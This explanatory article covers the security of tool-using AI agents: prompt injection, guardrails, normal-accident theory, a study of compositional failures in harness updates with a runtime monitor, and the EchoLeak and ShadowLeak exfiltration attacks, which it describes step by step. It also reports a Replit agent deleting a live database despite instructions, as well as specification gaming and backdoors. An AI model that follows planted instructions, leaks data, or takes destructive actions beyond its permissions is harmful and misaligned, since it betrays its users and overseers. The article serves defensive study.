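# Security of AI systems connected to tools: unforeseen failures, testing before release and runtime guardrails

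## What is a complex AI system, and what counts as a failure of its security?

A complex AI system is a language model connected to tools, stored data, outside services and sometimes other models. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. When it is connected to a mail account, a calendar and a folder of documents, it can also send messages, move meetings and change files, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. Research on the security of these systems covers both attacks by outsiders who manipulate them and damage the systems cause without an attacker.

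Most of these systems are agents, meaning language models that run in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a file reader, a mail account or a payment system. The harness is the software around the model that holds its prompts, memory and tools and carries out its calls. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness and attributes its popularity to a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain in early 2026. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes the same distinction, describing Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

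### One request through the agent loop

Suppose a client named Tom emails Dana to ask for the latest budget and whether she can meet on Thursday. Dana tells her assistant to answer him, check her calendar and attach the budget from the shared folder.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains standing instructions from the assistant's developer, a list of the available tools with a description of each, any stored notes that look relevant (that Dana dislikes morning meetings, say) and Dana's request. The model reads all of this and writes a call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool for reading mail and the message to open. The call has no effect until the harness carries it out. The harness does so, adds the text of Tom's message to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

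On the second pass, the model calls the calendar, and the harness returns a free hour on Thursday afternoon. The model then searches the folder, finds three files with "budget" in their names, and picks the newest. It writes a reply and calls the mail tool with Tom's address, the reply and the attachment. Once the harness confirms that the mail has gone, the model writes a sentence for Dana instead of another call, and the loop stops. Dana's single request took five passes through the model, and she saw only the output of the last. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the harness runs these rounds of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

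The model keeps nothing between passes, so it needs the whole prompt again each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the bare model a stateless text-completion engine and assigns it only the reasoning. The harness, which is the code around the model, runs the tools, routes messages between agents and users, logs each step and manages memory. That memory ranges from the current prompt to a scratchpad of working notes to a database that outlasts the session. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when the run may stop. Much of an agent's security therefore depends on code outside the model.

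Tools differ in how much harm they can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The assistant used only retrieval tools for Dana until it sent the mail, which required an execution tool.

The assistant may use tools that its developer didn't write. The calendar tool, for example, may come from another company through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, describes each one in text for the model to read, and runs the calls it receives. Developers like MCP because one connector can serve many agents. But *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such protocols specify only the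 format of a call, not when or under what policy an agent should make it. A correctly formatted call could list Dana's meetings or delete them all.

The assistant also needs credentials, the passwords or access keys that let it into Dana's accounts. The quickest way to supply them is to lend it Dana's own login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, considers this "functionally equivalent to giving another person your password". It objects partly because the logs then record the assistant's actions as Dana's, so an investigator cannot tell afterwards which of them acted.

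A larger system may contain other agents. One model might plan the work while another carries it out, or the assistant might hand the folder search to a second agent and get back only a summary. In both cases, text from one model becomes part of another model's prompt.

In ordinary software, a programmer normally writes the sequence of steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model chooses the steps as it goes, partly based on what it has just read. Kim and colleagues grade agents on seven dimensions of flexibility, including how trustworthy their inputs are, how sensitive the data they can reach is, and who determines their steps. They find that more flexibility generally gives an attacker more places to start. Dana's assistant is flexible on most of these dimensions. It reads mail that anyone can send, has access to private files, picks its own steps and can act on what it finds. Without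 those features it would be safer, but it could no longer answer Tom.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long rested on three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that information and systems change only in ways their owner permits, and availability means that they work when somebody needs them. US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident chiefly as an event that jeopardises one of the three "without lawful authority", a definition that reappears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

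Dana's assistant could fail in each of these ways. If it attaches the staff salary list to the reply instead of the budget, it breaches confidentiality. If it tidies the budget before sending it and overwrites the figures in the shared copy, it damages the budget's integrity. If it gets stuck and calls the mail service thousands of times until the service locks the account, Dana can't use her own email, which is a failure of availability.

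An attacker could cause any of these failures, but none of them requires one. The three properties describe what the owner loses, whatever the cause. The phrase about lawful authority is also harder to apply to an agent than to a burglar, because Dana did give the assistant access to the folder. She did not give it permission to use that access to attach the salary list, but a login does not record the purposes for which access was given.

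### Exploits and unintended consequences

An exploit is the deliberate use of a weakness to make a system do what its owner did not permit. An unintended consequence is harm that a system causes while pursuing its task, without an attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides failures more finely. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) issued the request in January 2026 to collect advice from developers and security researchers. The request covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes flaws that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login check, and the use of agents as weapons against others.

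That leaves three kinds of risk. The first is hostile data. The model is sound, but somebody has planted text where the agent will read it, such as a message in Dana's inbox that contains instructions for her assistant. The second is a compromised model. Somebody has tampered with the model, for instance by building in a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Dana's assistant might work faultlessly for months until the phrase appeared in an email. The third is harmful action without any hostile input. Suppose the assistant cannot tell which of the three budget files is the latest, so it gives Tom access to the entire folder, which also contains the salary list. The center's own example is specification gaming, in which a model meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose.

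The center drew the line between hostile data and compromised models slightly differently in two documents. Its formal request groups data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) with attacks through data. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the announcement that followed four days later, gives data poisoning as an example of an insecure model. Both kinds of attack are deliberate, so they count as exploits, while harmful action without hostile input counts as an unintended consequence.

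In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA named serious cases of this last kind "control incidents". The term covers significant actions by an agent that breach its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. Harm caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor does not qualify, because the agencies count such actions as instructed. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. NIST may adopt this distinction in its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents and a second for misuse, malfunction and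 other unintended actions.

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports an argument against relying too heavily on the distinction between accidents and attacks. The argument comes from OWASP, a non-profit body that catalogues software weaknesses. In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could have used the same permissions, and OWASP concludes that containing accidents and containing attacks are the same job. That seems right for permissions, but less so for other defences. A filter that catches planted text would not have helped Replit's customer, because the assistant had not read any.

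### Prompt injection

Now suppose an attacker wrote the email that appears to come from Tom. Below the question about Thursday, the attacker has added a paragraph, in type too faint for Dana to notice, that tells any AI assistant reading it to send other files from the folder to an outside address. The assistant opens the email on its first pass, and the harness adds the text to the prompt, including the faint paragraph. If the model treats that paragraph as part of its task, its next call will follow the attacker's instructions, and the harness will carry out that call with Dana's credentials.

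This is prompt injection: instructions planted in text that a model reads, so that it serves the attacker. It is indirect when the instructions arrive through a document, a page or a tool result, as here, and direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input. The indirect form asks very little of the attacker, who needs no access to the assistant and only has to leave text where it will look. (US officials also speak of agent "hijacking", which FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* explains in much the same terms.)

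The root cause is that the model receives the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the body of the email as one stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes language. According to Help Net Security, there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. The assistant works by turning text into operations, so a sentence in Tom's email can become an operation on Dana's files, which cannot happen in an ordinary mail program that only displays the email.

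Developers can make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. The harness can put labels around outside text, and training can teach the model to rank its developer's words above a stranger's, an approach called instruction hierarchy that NIST lists among the newer defences. But the labels are also tokens, and the learned ranking is a tendency that clever wording may overcome. Stripping every request out of incoming mail wouldn't help either, because Tom's genuine message consists of requests, for a meeting and a budget, that Dana wants the assistant to act on. The model has to use the token stream alone to work out which requests carry her authority.

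### Runtime guardrails

Developers can try to prevent such failures by training the model before release to ignore planted instructions more often and stay within its task. They can also test the finished system, which shows how it behaves in the cases they thought to try. They do both before an attacker writes the forged email from Tom.

A runtime guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can allow, change, delay or block what the agent reads or does while it runs. The model only proposes a call and the harness has to execute it, so a guardrail can check the call in between. In Dana's case, a guardrail might let the calendar lookup through, remove the suspicious paragraph before the model reads the email, hold the outgoing reply until Dana approves it, or refuse to send files to an address she has never written to. Some guardrails use a second model to judge what is happening,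 and others apply fixed rules in ordinary code.

A line in the developer's instructions that forbids the assistant to send files out of the company is not a guardrail in this sense, though people often take it for one, because it is not "outside the agent's own reasoning". The model reads it in the same stream of text as the planted paragraph and may follow the paragraph instead. *What makes a harness a harness* recommends engineering around the model, by checking the agent's claims against the real state of things and giving the sensitive steps to ordinary code that does not rely on those claims. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts fixed checks of this sort, which it calls hooks, among the standard parts of a harness.

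Guardrails supplement the monitoring that companies already do on their networks and accounts. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that such monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For example, the theft of Dana's files appears on the network as an email with an attachment from Dana's account. The *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings but are insufficient for the full range of threats. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who answered the January request that the old principles of cybersecurity still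 apply but need adapting for agents. The October practices accordingly call for monitoring the model and the harness as well as the host computer and the network, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Checking in more places does not settle how to judge what is found there. An email that sends the budget to an unfamiliar address may be a theft in progress, or it may be Dana's reply to a colleague of Tom's who has just taken over the account. A guardrail that examines the outgoing call without Dana's request cannot tell which.

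## Why do parts that are safe alone become unsafe together?

Dana's assistant could send the salary list to Tom even if every part of it worked correctly. The search tool is supposed to find files and the mail tool to send them. The harm comes from using one after the other on the wrong file. Sociologists and engineers studied failures like this in power stations and telephone networks long before anyone built an agent, and they disagreed about whether good management could prevent them. In September 2026, a group in Hong Kong measured such failures in agents by testing changes separately and then together.

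### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow's encyclopedia entry summarising his work, four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the four produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made the situation worse by responding as they had been trained to. More than half of the reactor core melted.

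Perrow uses the terms "system accident" and "normal accident" for cases where small failures interact and defeat the safeguards. The designers did not anticipate the interaction, and the procedures and training did not cover it. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system's design, even if they are rare.

Perrow attributes system accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that there is little time or slack to stop one failure from causing the next. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a system accident, however hard people try to prevent it. An assembly line has little interactive complexity, because a fault in the middle won't combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university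 has a lot of interactive complexity, but it is loosely coupled, because a dean can reverse a bad decision and a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher.

Agents closely match the features Perrow lists for interactive complexity. One is the common-mode connection, in which several functions depend on the same part. Everything in Dana's assistant depends on the same prompt and the same model. Another feature is feedback. If the assistant picks the wrong budget file early on, the mistake stays in the prompt and influences everything it does afterwards. Information is also indirect, because the model gets information about the folder only through the text its tools return, and Dana learns what happened only from the assistant's closing sentence. Finally, understanding is limited, because nobody can reliably work out in advance how a model will respond to a new mixture of text.

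Coupling is harder to judge. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. A reactor core, for example, stays hot while the operators decide what to do. A harness can hold an email overnight without damaging anything, and the assistant can check the calendar before or after it searches the folder. An agent is loosely coupled by these criteria, but in practice it loses much of this slack because the harness usually carries out a call as soon as the model writes it, and Dana can't recall an email once Tom has read it.

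Perrow also notes that loosely coupled systems often have buffers that nobody designed. For example, a human assistant about to send the salary list might happen to mention it to a colleague, who would object. An agent pauses only where a developer has made it pause. The developer therefore largely decides how tightly coupled the agent is by choosing which calls must wait for a check, and has much more freedom in this than the designer of a reactor.

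In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe one such case, a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core. A guardrail could backfire in a similar way. A filter that deleted suspicious text from Dana's incoming mail might also delete Tom's request not to share the budget with anyone else.

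Perrow supported his theory mainly by reconstructing accidents, and he found several in nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft and ships that fit his definition of a system accident. But he excludes most of the famous disasters of the 1980s, including Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez*, because he thinks people caused them through large, avoidable mistakes. He also says that failures of single components are vastly more frequent than system accidents. The theory therefore accounts for only a small share of accidents, and its prediction that a system accident will happen "eventually" is difficult to refute.

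Perrow criticises investigators who blame an accident on two conditions they find afterwards, without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident. This selection problem also affects a theory built largely from accidents. He does address the opposite mistake of inferring safety from a clean record. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the US over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. They weren't, because other conditions, such as a crowded neighbourhood downwind, happened to be absent.

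### The high-reliability reply

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead looked for organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on flight operations aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. They were also studying air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live weapons. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost all of them leave within about forty months. Under Perrow's theory, accidents should be likely in these conditions.

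Rochlin and colleagues credit the carriers' safety to how crews work and learn. Training never stops, and nearly everyone aboard teaches someone else while learning the next job. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck must halt flight operations if he sees danger, and he is not punished for a false alarm. After a refit, the crew spends weeks handling individual aircraft before gradually building up to crowded decks. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

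The sailor's power to stop deck operations bears on one of Perrow's main arguments, that complexity and tight coupling make contradictory demands on an organisation. He thinks tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity calls for local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected interaction. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both. The carriers seem to manage it, at least in peacetime, by keeping a strict formal hierarchy but running flight operations in a much flatter, more collegial way.

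Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures showing 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The aircraft and the ships also changed over those six decades, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from organisation.

Dulac and colleagues, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, do not think these cases answer Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, by dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert a plane. The engineers also quote the Berkeley researchers' 1991 statement that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of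 interactive complexity.

The point about coupling seems right to me only in part for carriers, but it is strong for air traffic control.

The point about technical knowledge is weaker, because Rochlin and colleagues also say that nobody, on or off the ship, can know the content and sequence of every task. So even if a sailor understands his own equipment thoroughly, there may be no one who understands the whole ship.

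The Berkeley group's research also has a selection problem. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the organisations in the original research as subunits "charged with doing their tasks without major incident". Perrow started from accidents and the Berkeley group started from places that rarely had them, so we can't tell from either sample how often complex, tightly coupled systems fail.

Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic for a different reason. He considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy (backups and extra protective devices), and they agree that it adds complexity. Other remedies make a system simpler. Engineers can remove a hazard, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or add an interlock that prevents a dangerous sequence. They can also limit the damage without predicting its cause, just as a ship carries lifeboats without a list of every way it might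 sink. If Dana moves the salary list out of the shared folder, her assistant becomes both simpler and safer.

Loosening the coupling looks like the lesson that applies better to agents. Much of the carriers' safety depends on a crew that can sense trouble and stop, and an unattended agent has no crew. A carrier also gets weeks of trials after a refit, while an agent may use a new tool on the next request.

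### Feature interaction and the confused deputy

The accidents Perrow describes begin when something breaks. Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen when every component works as intended, and there are many examples in software.

Telephone engineers call this the feature interaction problem. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the family telephone to a premium-rate number, and a child calls a friend whose line forwards every call to that number. The blocking feature checks only the number the child dials, and the forwarding feature sends the call where the friend asked. Both features work as designed, but together they let the child reach the blocked number.

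Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They argue that the risk lies less in individual tool calls than in the way tools, data and context combine. Their example is a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and when the user agrees, it emails the colleagues to explain the change and mentions the appointment.

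No attacker took part, and each tool worked as intended. The agent needed to read the calendar to find the clash and email the colleagues to tell them the new time. Doshi and colleagues note that a second model checking outgoing mail might still miss the leak if it failed to infer from the appointment's title that the matter was private.

The confused deputy is a related problem in which somebody does exploit the combination. Norm Hardy, a programmer, named it in 1988. He described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, on a machine shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler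 did, and it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted on behalf of others, and it was confused because it used its own authority to carry out a customer's instruction. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to the file. Dana's assistant is in the same position when it reads an email forged to look like it came from Tom. The sender can't open Dana's folder, but the assistant can, and the file service checks only Dana's credentials. An agent is even easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler because it receives data and instructions in one stream, while the compiler received the file name separately from its instructions.

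Hardy's remedy was to make whoever names a file also supply the permission to use it. The customer could then have named the billing file but not supplied permission to write to it. This remedy is hard to apply to an agent, because Dana wants her assistant to find files for Tom that Tom can't open himself.

### Testing two safe updates together

These examples show that working parts can combine badly, but they don't show whether ordinary changes to an agent cause this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested this in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026). They studied agents whose harness changes with experience. Such an agent might store a lesson from a past task in its memory, rewrite its prompt, save a procedure as a reusable skill or acquire a new tool. The model stays the same, but changes to the harness carry over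 to later tasks.

In one hypothetical example, an agent has a rule that members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts on its list. An update to the prompt adds a man named Bob to the group, and an update to the memory adds an account to the list. Either update alone is harmless, but together they let Bob use the account, although nobody decided that he should. A reviewer who looked at each update separately would have had no reason to reject either.

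To look for real cases, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of updates to different components and ran the same request with neither update, with each update alone, and with both, holding everything else constant. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe with neither update, and was both safe and able to do the task with each update alone. If the agent then did something unsafe with both updates, they examined its tool calls and the results for evidence that the behaviour arose only from the combination. They called such a case a compositional safety failure.

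The screening had already removed any update that caused trouble alone, so it is hard to attribute the failures to a single bad update. The researchers fixed the list of pairs before they looked at the joint results, so they could not select the pairs that failed. No attacker wrote any of the updates. The agent ran on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, and the tasks came from three public benchmarks.

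On AgentDojo, 22 of the 157 eligible pairs failed (14.01%), compared with 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench (18.18%) and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench (1.53%). The researchers then tested three updates at a time, which takes eight configurations, and counted a triple as a failure only if the agent was unsafe with all three updates but safe in the other seven configurations. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible triples failed (10.87%), and on Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 did (0.52%). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible triples, too few to use.

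A common shortcut in software testing is to test every pair of settings instead of every possible combination. Testing every pair would have found nothing wrong in these 18 triples.

The existence of the failures is much more informative than the percentages. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system, and the design of their cases reflects this. All the AgentDojo requests were variants of a single banking task, calculating a refund. Combining 60 variants, ten memory or prompt updates and one tool update gave 600 pairs. Every pair contained the same tool, so the 22 failures may be a few underlying problems that recurred under different wording.

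Agent-SafetyBench provided too few cases to estimate the failure rate precisely. Only 11 of 182 pairs passed the screening, and with 2 failures in 11, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

Agent Security Bench is more varied, with ten simulated professional agents in fields such as finance, medicine and law. For each agent, the researchers chose one tool with potentially serious consequences, such as a controller for shutting down a system. They used ordinary tasks and dropped four whose wording might have authorised its use. But the tools came from the benchmark's catalogue, which pairs each one with an attack, so they were not quite what an agent would acquire through normal work. The agents never saw the attack instructions.

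Chance may also account for some of the failures. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same configuration. If an agent misused a tool at random in 1.5% of runs, whatever updates it had, about 1.5% of the joint runs would look like compositional failures, which is close to the rate on Agent Security Bench. Their inspection of the tool calls partly guards against this, but repeated runs would have been a stronger test.

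All the results also come from one model, so they don't show whether a more capable model would notice that Bob has no business with the account or would find more ways to combine whatever it has available. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, found a similar problem with capability, in that competence at separate skills does not reliably lead to success on a whole task.

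### Counting the combinations

One response is to test every combination before accepting an update, and Zhang and colleagues calculate how many there are. They group the parts of a harness into three types: memory, tools, and a single type for prompts and skills. A state is one version of one part, such as a particular stored note. A combination takes one state from each of at least two types.

Suppose each of the three types has *n* states. There are three ways to choose two types, and each gives *n*² combinations. Choosing all three gives *n*³ more, for a total of 3*n*² + *n*³. With 10 states of each type, that makes 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 combinations. With 20, it makes 1,200 + 8,000 = 9,200, so doubling the number of states produces about seven times as many combinations.

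Each update also requires more checking. If an agent has *n* states of each of the three types, a new state can combine with any state of either other type, or with one of each, which adds *n*² + 2*n* combinations. Storing one more note adds 120 combinations for an agent with 10 states of each type, and 440 for an agent with 20.

These figures leave out combinations of parts of the same type, such as two stored notes, which can also interact badly. In that respect, the figures are too low. Zhang and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which harmless experiences in an agent's memory together weakened its safety, and harmless skills together made it perform worse.

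An unsafe combination also causes no failure until a request makes the agent use its parts together, which can take months. If no test causes the agent to retrieve the note about the bank account, a harness that contains both the note and Bob's authorisation will pass. Testing each of the 1,300 combinations on 60 requests, the number of variants in the AgentDojo experiment, would take 78,000 runs and might still miss the request that triggers the failure.

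### Checking only the combinations in use

Zhang and colleagues propose checking most combinations only when an agent uses them. Their runtime monitor maps states that might act together as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join three or more points. An ordinary network links points only in pairs, so it cannot directly record a danger that arises only when three updates are all present.

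When the harness changes, the monitor adds the new state to the map without rebuilding the rest, then looks at states up to three steps away. It proposes combinations that include the new state, and a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, discards those that seem implausible.

While the agent works, the monitor records which states have become active in the current decision. In Bob's case, the prompt that authorises him would be active from the start. If the agent then retrieved the note about the account, this would complete the link between the prompt and the note, and the monitor would call a safety checker before the next action took effect. If the checker found a violation, the monitor would block the action. The check happens again for each later action, because the request or the amount of money may have changed.

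The researchers compared the monitor with a check on every action and with two earlier methods, SHE and HarnessLens, that test updates before accepting them. SHE re-evaluates the whole harness, while HarnessLens tests selected changes relevant to behaviour. The table shows how many compositional failures still took effect and how much time each method added per task.

| Method | AgentDojo (157 pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench (11) | Agent Security Bench (1,243) | Added seconds per task |
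|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 22 | 2 | 19 | none |
| Check on every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.5 to 139.5 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77.1 to 137.8 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17.4 to 33.8 |
| Runtime monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 19.8 to 32.5 |

With the monitor, the failure rate was at most 1.27%, and the checker was called on 20.1 to 33.6% of the agent's proposed actions. The monitor protected almost as well as checking every action and took roughly a quarter of the time. It still added about 20 to 30 seconds to each task, which Dana might accept for a bank transfer but probably not for looking at her calendar.

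Searching more of the map did not help much. On AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues found that four failures remained when the monitor searched within two steps of a new state, and two remained when it searched within three. Extending the search to four steps left the same two failures and raised the share of actions that needed a check from 33.6% to 47.6%.

The monitor's effect on useful work is less clear. With it running, the agent completed its task in 54.5 to 63.3% of the eligible cases, slightly more than with a check on every action. The comparison doesn't include a completion rate for the two updates together without a safety mechanism, so it doesn't show how much work the monitor prevented.

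The monitor can also respond only to combinations on its map, so if the smaller model wrongly discards a dangerous one, the agent can use it without triggering a check. In these tests, the checker applied the same definition of a safety violation that the researchers used to score the results, an advantage it would lack elsewhere. The low failure rates therefore show mainly that the monitor called the checker at the right moments. Outside a benchmark, the checker would have to decide whether anyone meant Bob to have access to the account, and neither update contains that information.

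## How do attackers exploit the connections between models and tools?

The unsafe combinations that the Hong Kong group measured arose by accident, but an attacker can create one deliberately by taking over something an agent relies on, such as a document it reads, a tool it calls, the code it runs on or another agent. The attacker can then use the agent's access without breaking into the accounts behind it.

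### An email that makes an assistant leak files

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. The attacker has no account at the target organisation and cannot put questions to Copilot, and can only send an employee an email. The attack works even if the employee never opens the email or clicks on anything, as long as they keep using Copilot for ordinary work.

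The email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as a normal business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved the email and put it into the same prompt as the company's internal documents.

The model followed the instructions in the email and copied sensitive details from the documents into a web address in its answer. A filter meant to remove links to outside sites missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made Copilot present the address as the location of an image. Programs that display Copilot's answers load images automatically, so the request for this image would carry the stolen details to the attacker's server.

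At first this failed because the browser had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the page could load images, and the attacker's site was not on it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the researchers sent the image request through that service, and the data got out. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email, because the email contained an instruction to leave it out.

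Copilot trusted an email from a stranger, the display program trusted Copilot's answer, and the security policy trusted Teams. The last two are reasonable if the first is, which is why an attack that began with one email could pass through all three.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

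Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak is the first known case in which a prompt injection extracted data from a production AI system seems too strong. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists similar exploits against more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was "real-world" in that the product was real, but it had no known victims.

### The lethal trifecta

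Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that it is dangerous for an AI agent to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can make it fetch the data and send it out.

EchoLeak needed all three capabilities. Without access to internal files, Copilot would have had nothing worth stealing. If Copilot had kept outside mail out of its prompts, the model would never have read the instructions. These two points are deductions, but the researchers saw the effect of removing the third capability when the content security policy blocked their image. The model had already followed the email's instructions and written the secret into its answer, but the secret didn't leave the company.

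The researchers could steal data again as soon as they found another way to send it out, so removing a capability means removing all of it. Copilot leaked data even though it couldn't send email on its own. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, since any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can carry data out. Vendors nevertheless usually respond to such reports by closing the route the researchers used, and the model may still follow planted instructions after that.

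A vendor can do this only for the tools it controls. MCP lets users combine tools from many sources, and nobody may have reviewed the combination on Dana's computer. Sometimes a single tool is enough for an attack. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers an official MCP server that could read public issues (reports that anyone can file), open the user's private code and publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore file an issue containing instructions and collect the private code from a public proposal. Willison cites this as an exploit that researchers had recently discovered.

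Meta has turned the trifecta into a limit, which it calls the "Agents Rule of Two". Help Net Security reports that an agent may have any two of the three capabilities without human approval, but needs a person involved if it has all three. Dana's assistant needs all three to answer Tom, so she would have to approve the reply. Meta defines the third capability more broadly than Willison does, as changing things or communicating externally, so the rule also covers an agent that cannot send data out but could follow a planted instruction to delete the folder.

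Who can notice a data theft depends partly on which computer sends the data out. In another demonstration, ShadowLeak, a crafted email instructed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The request went out from the service's own computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the user's browser and employer might therefore have had no record of it. The researchers reported the attack in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There is no public evidence of a campaign against real users.

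### A poisoned tool

Keeping strangers' text out of the prompt doesn't help if the tool is malicious. Kim and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" for two methods. An attacker can plant instructions in a tool's name or description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. For example, the description of Dana's calendar tool might include an instruction to add her private notes to every lookup. The attacker can instead put harmful code inside the tool, where the model will never see it.

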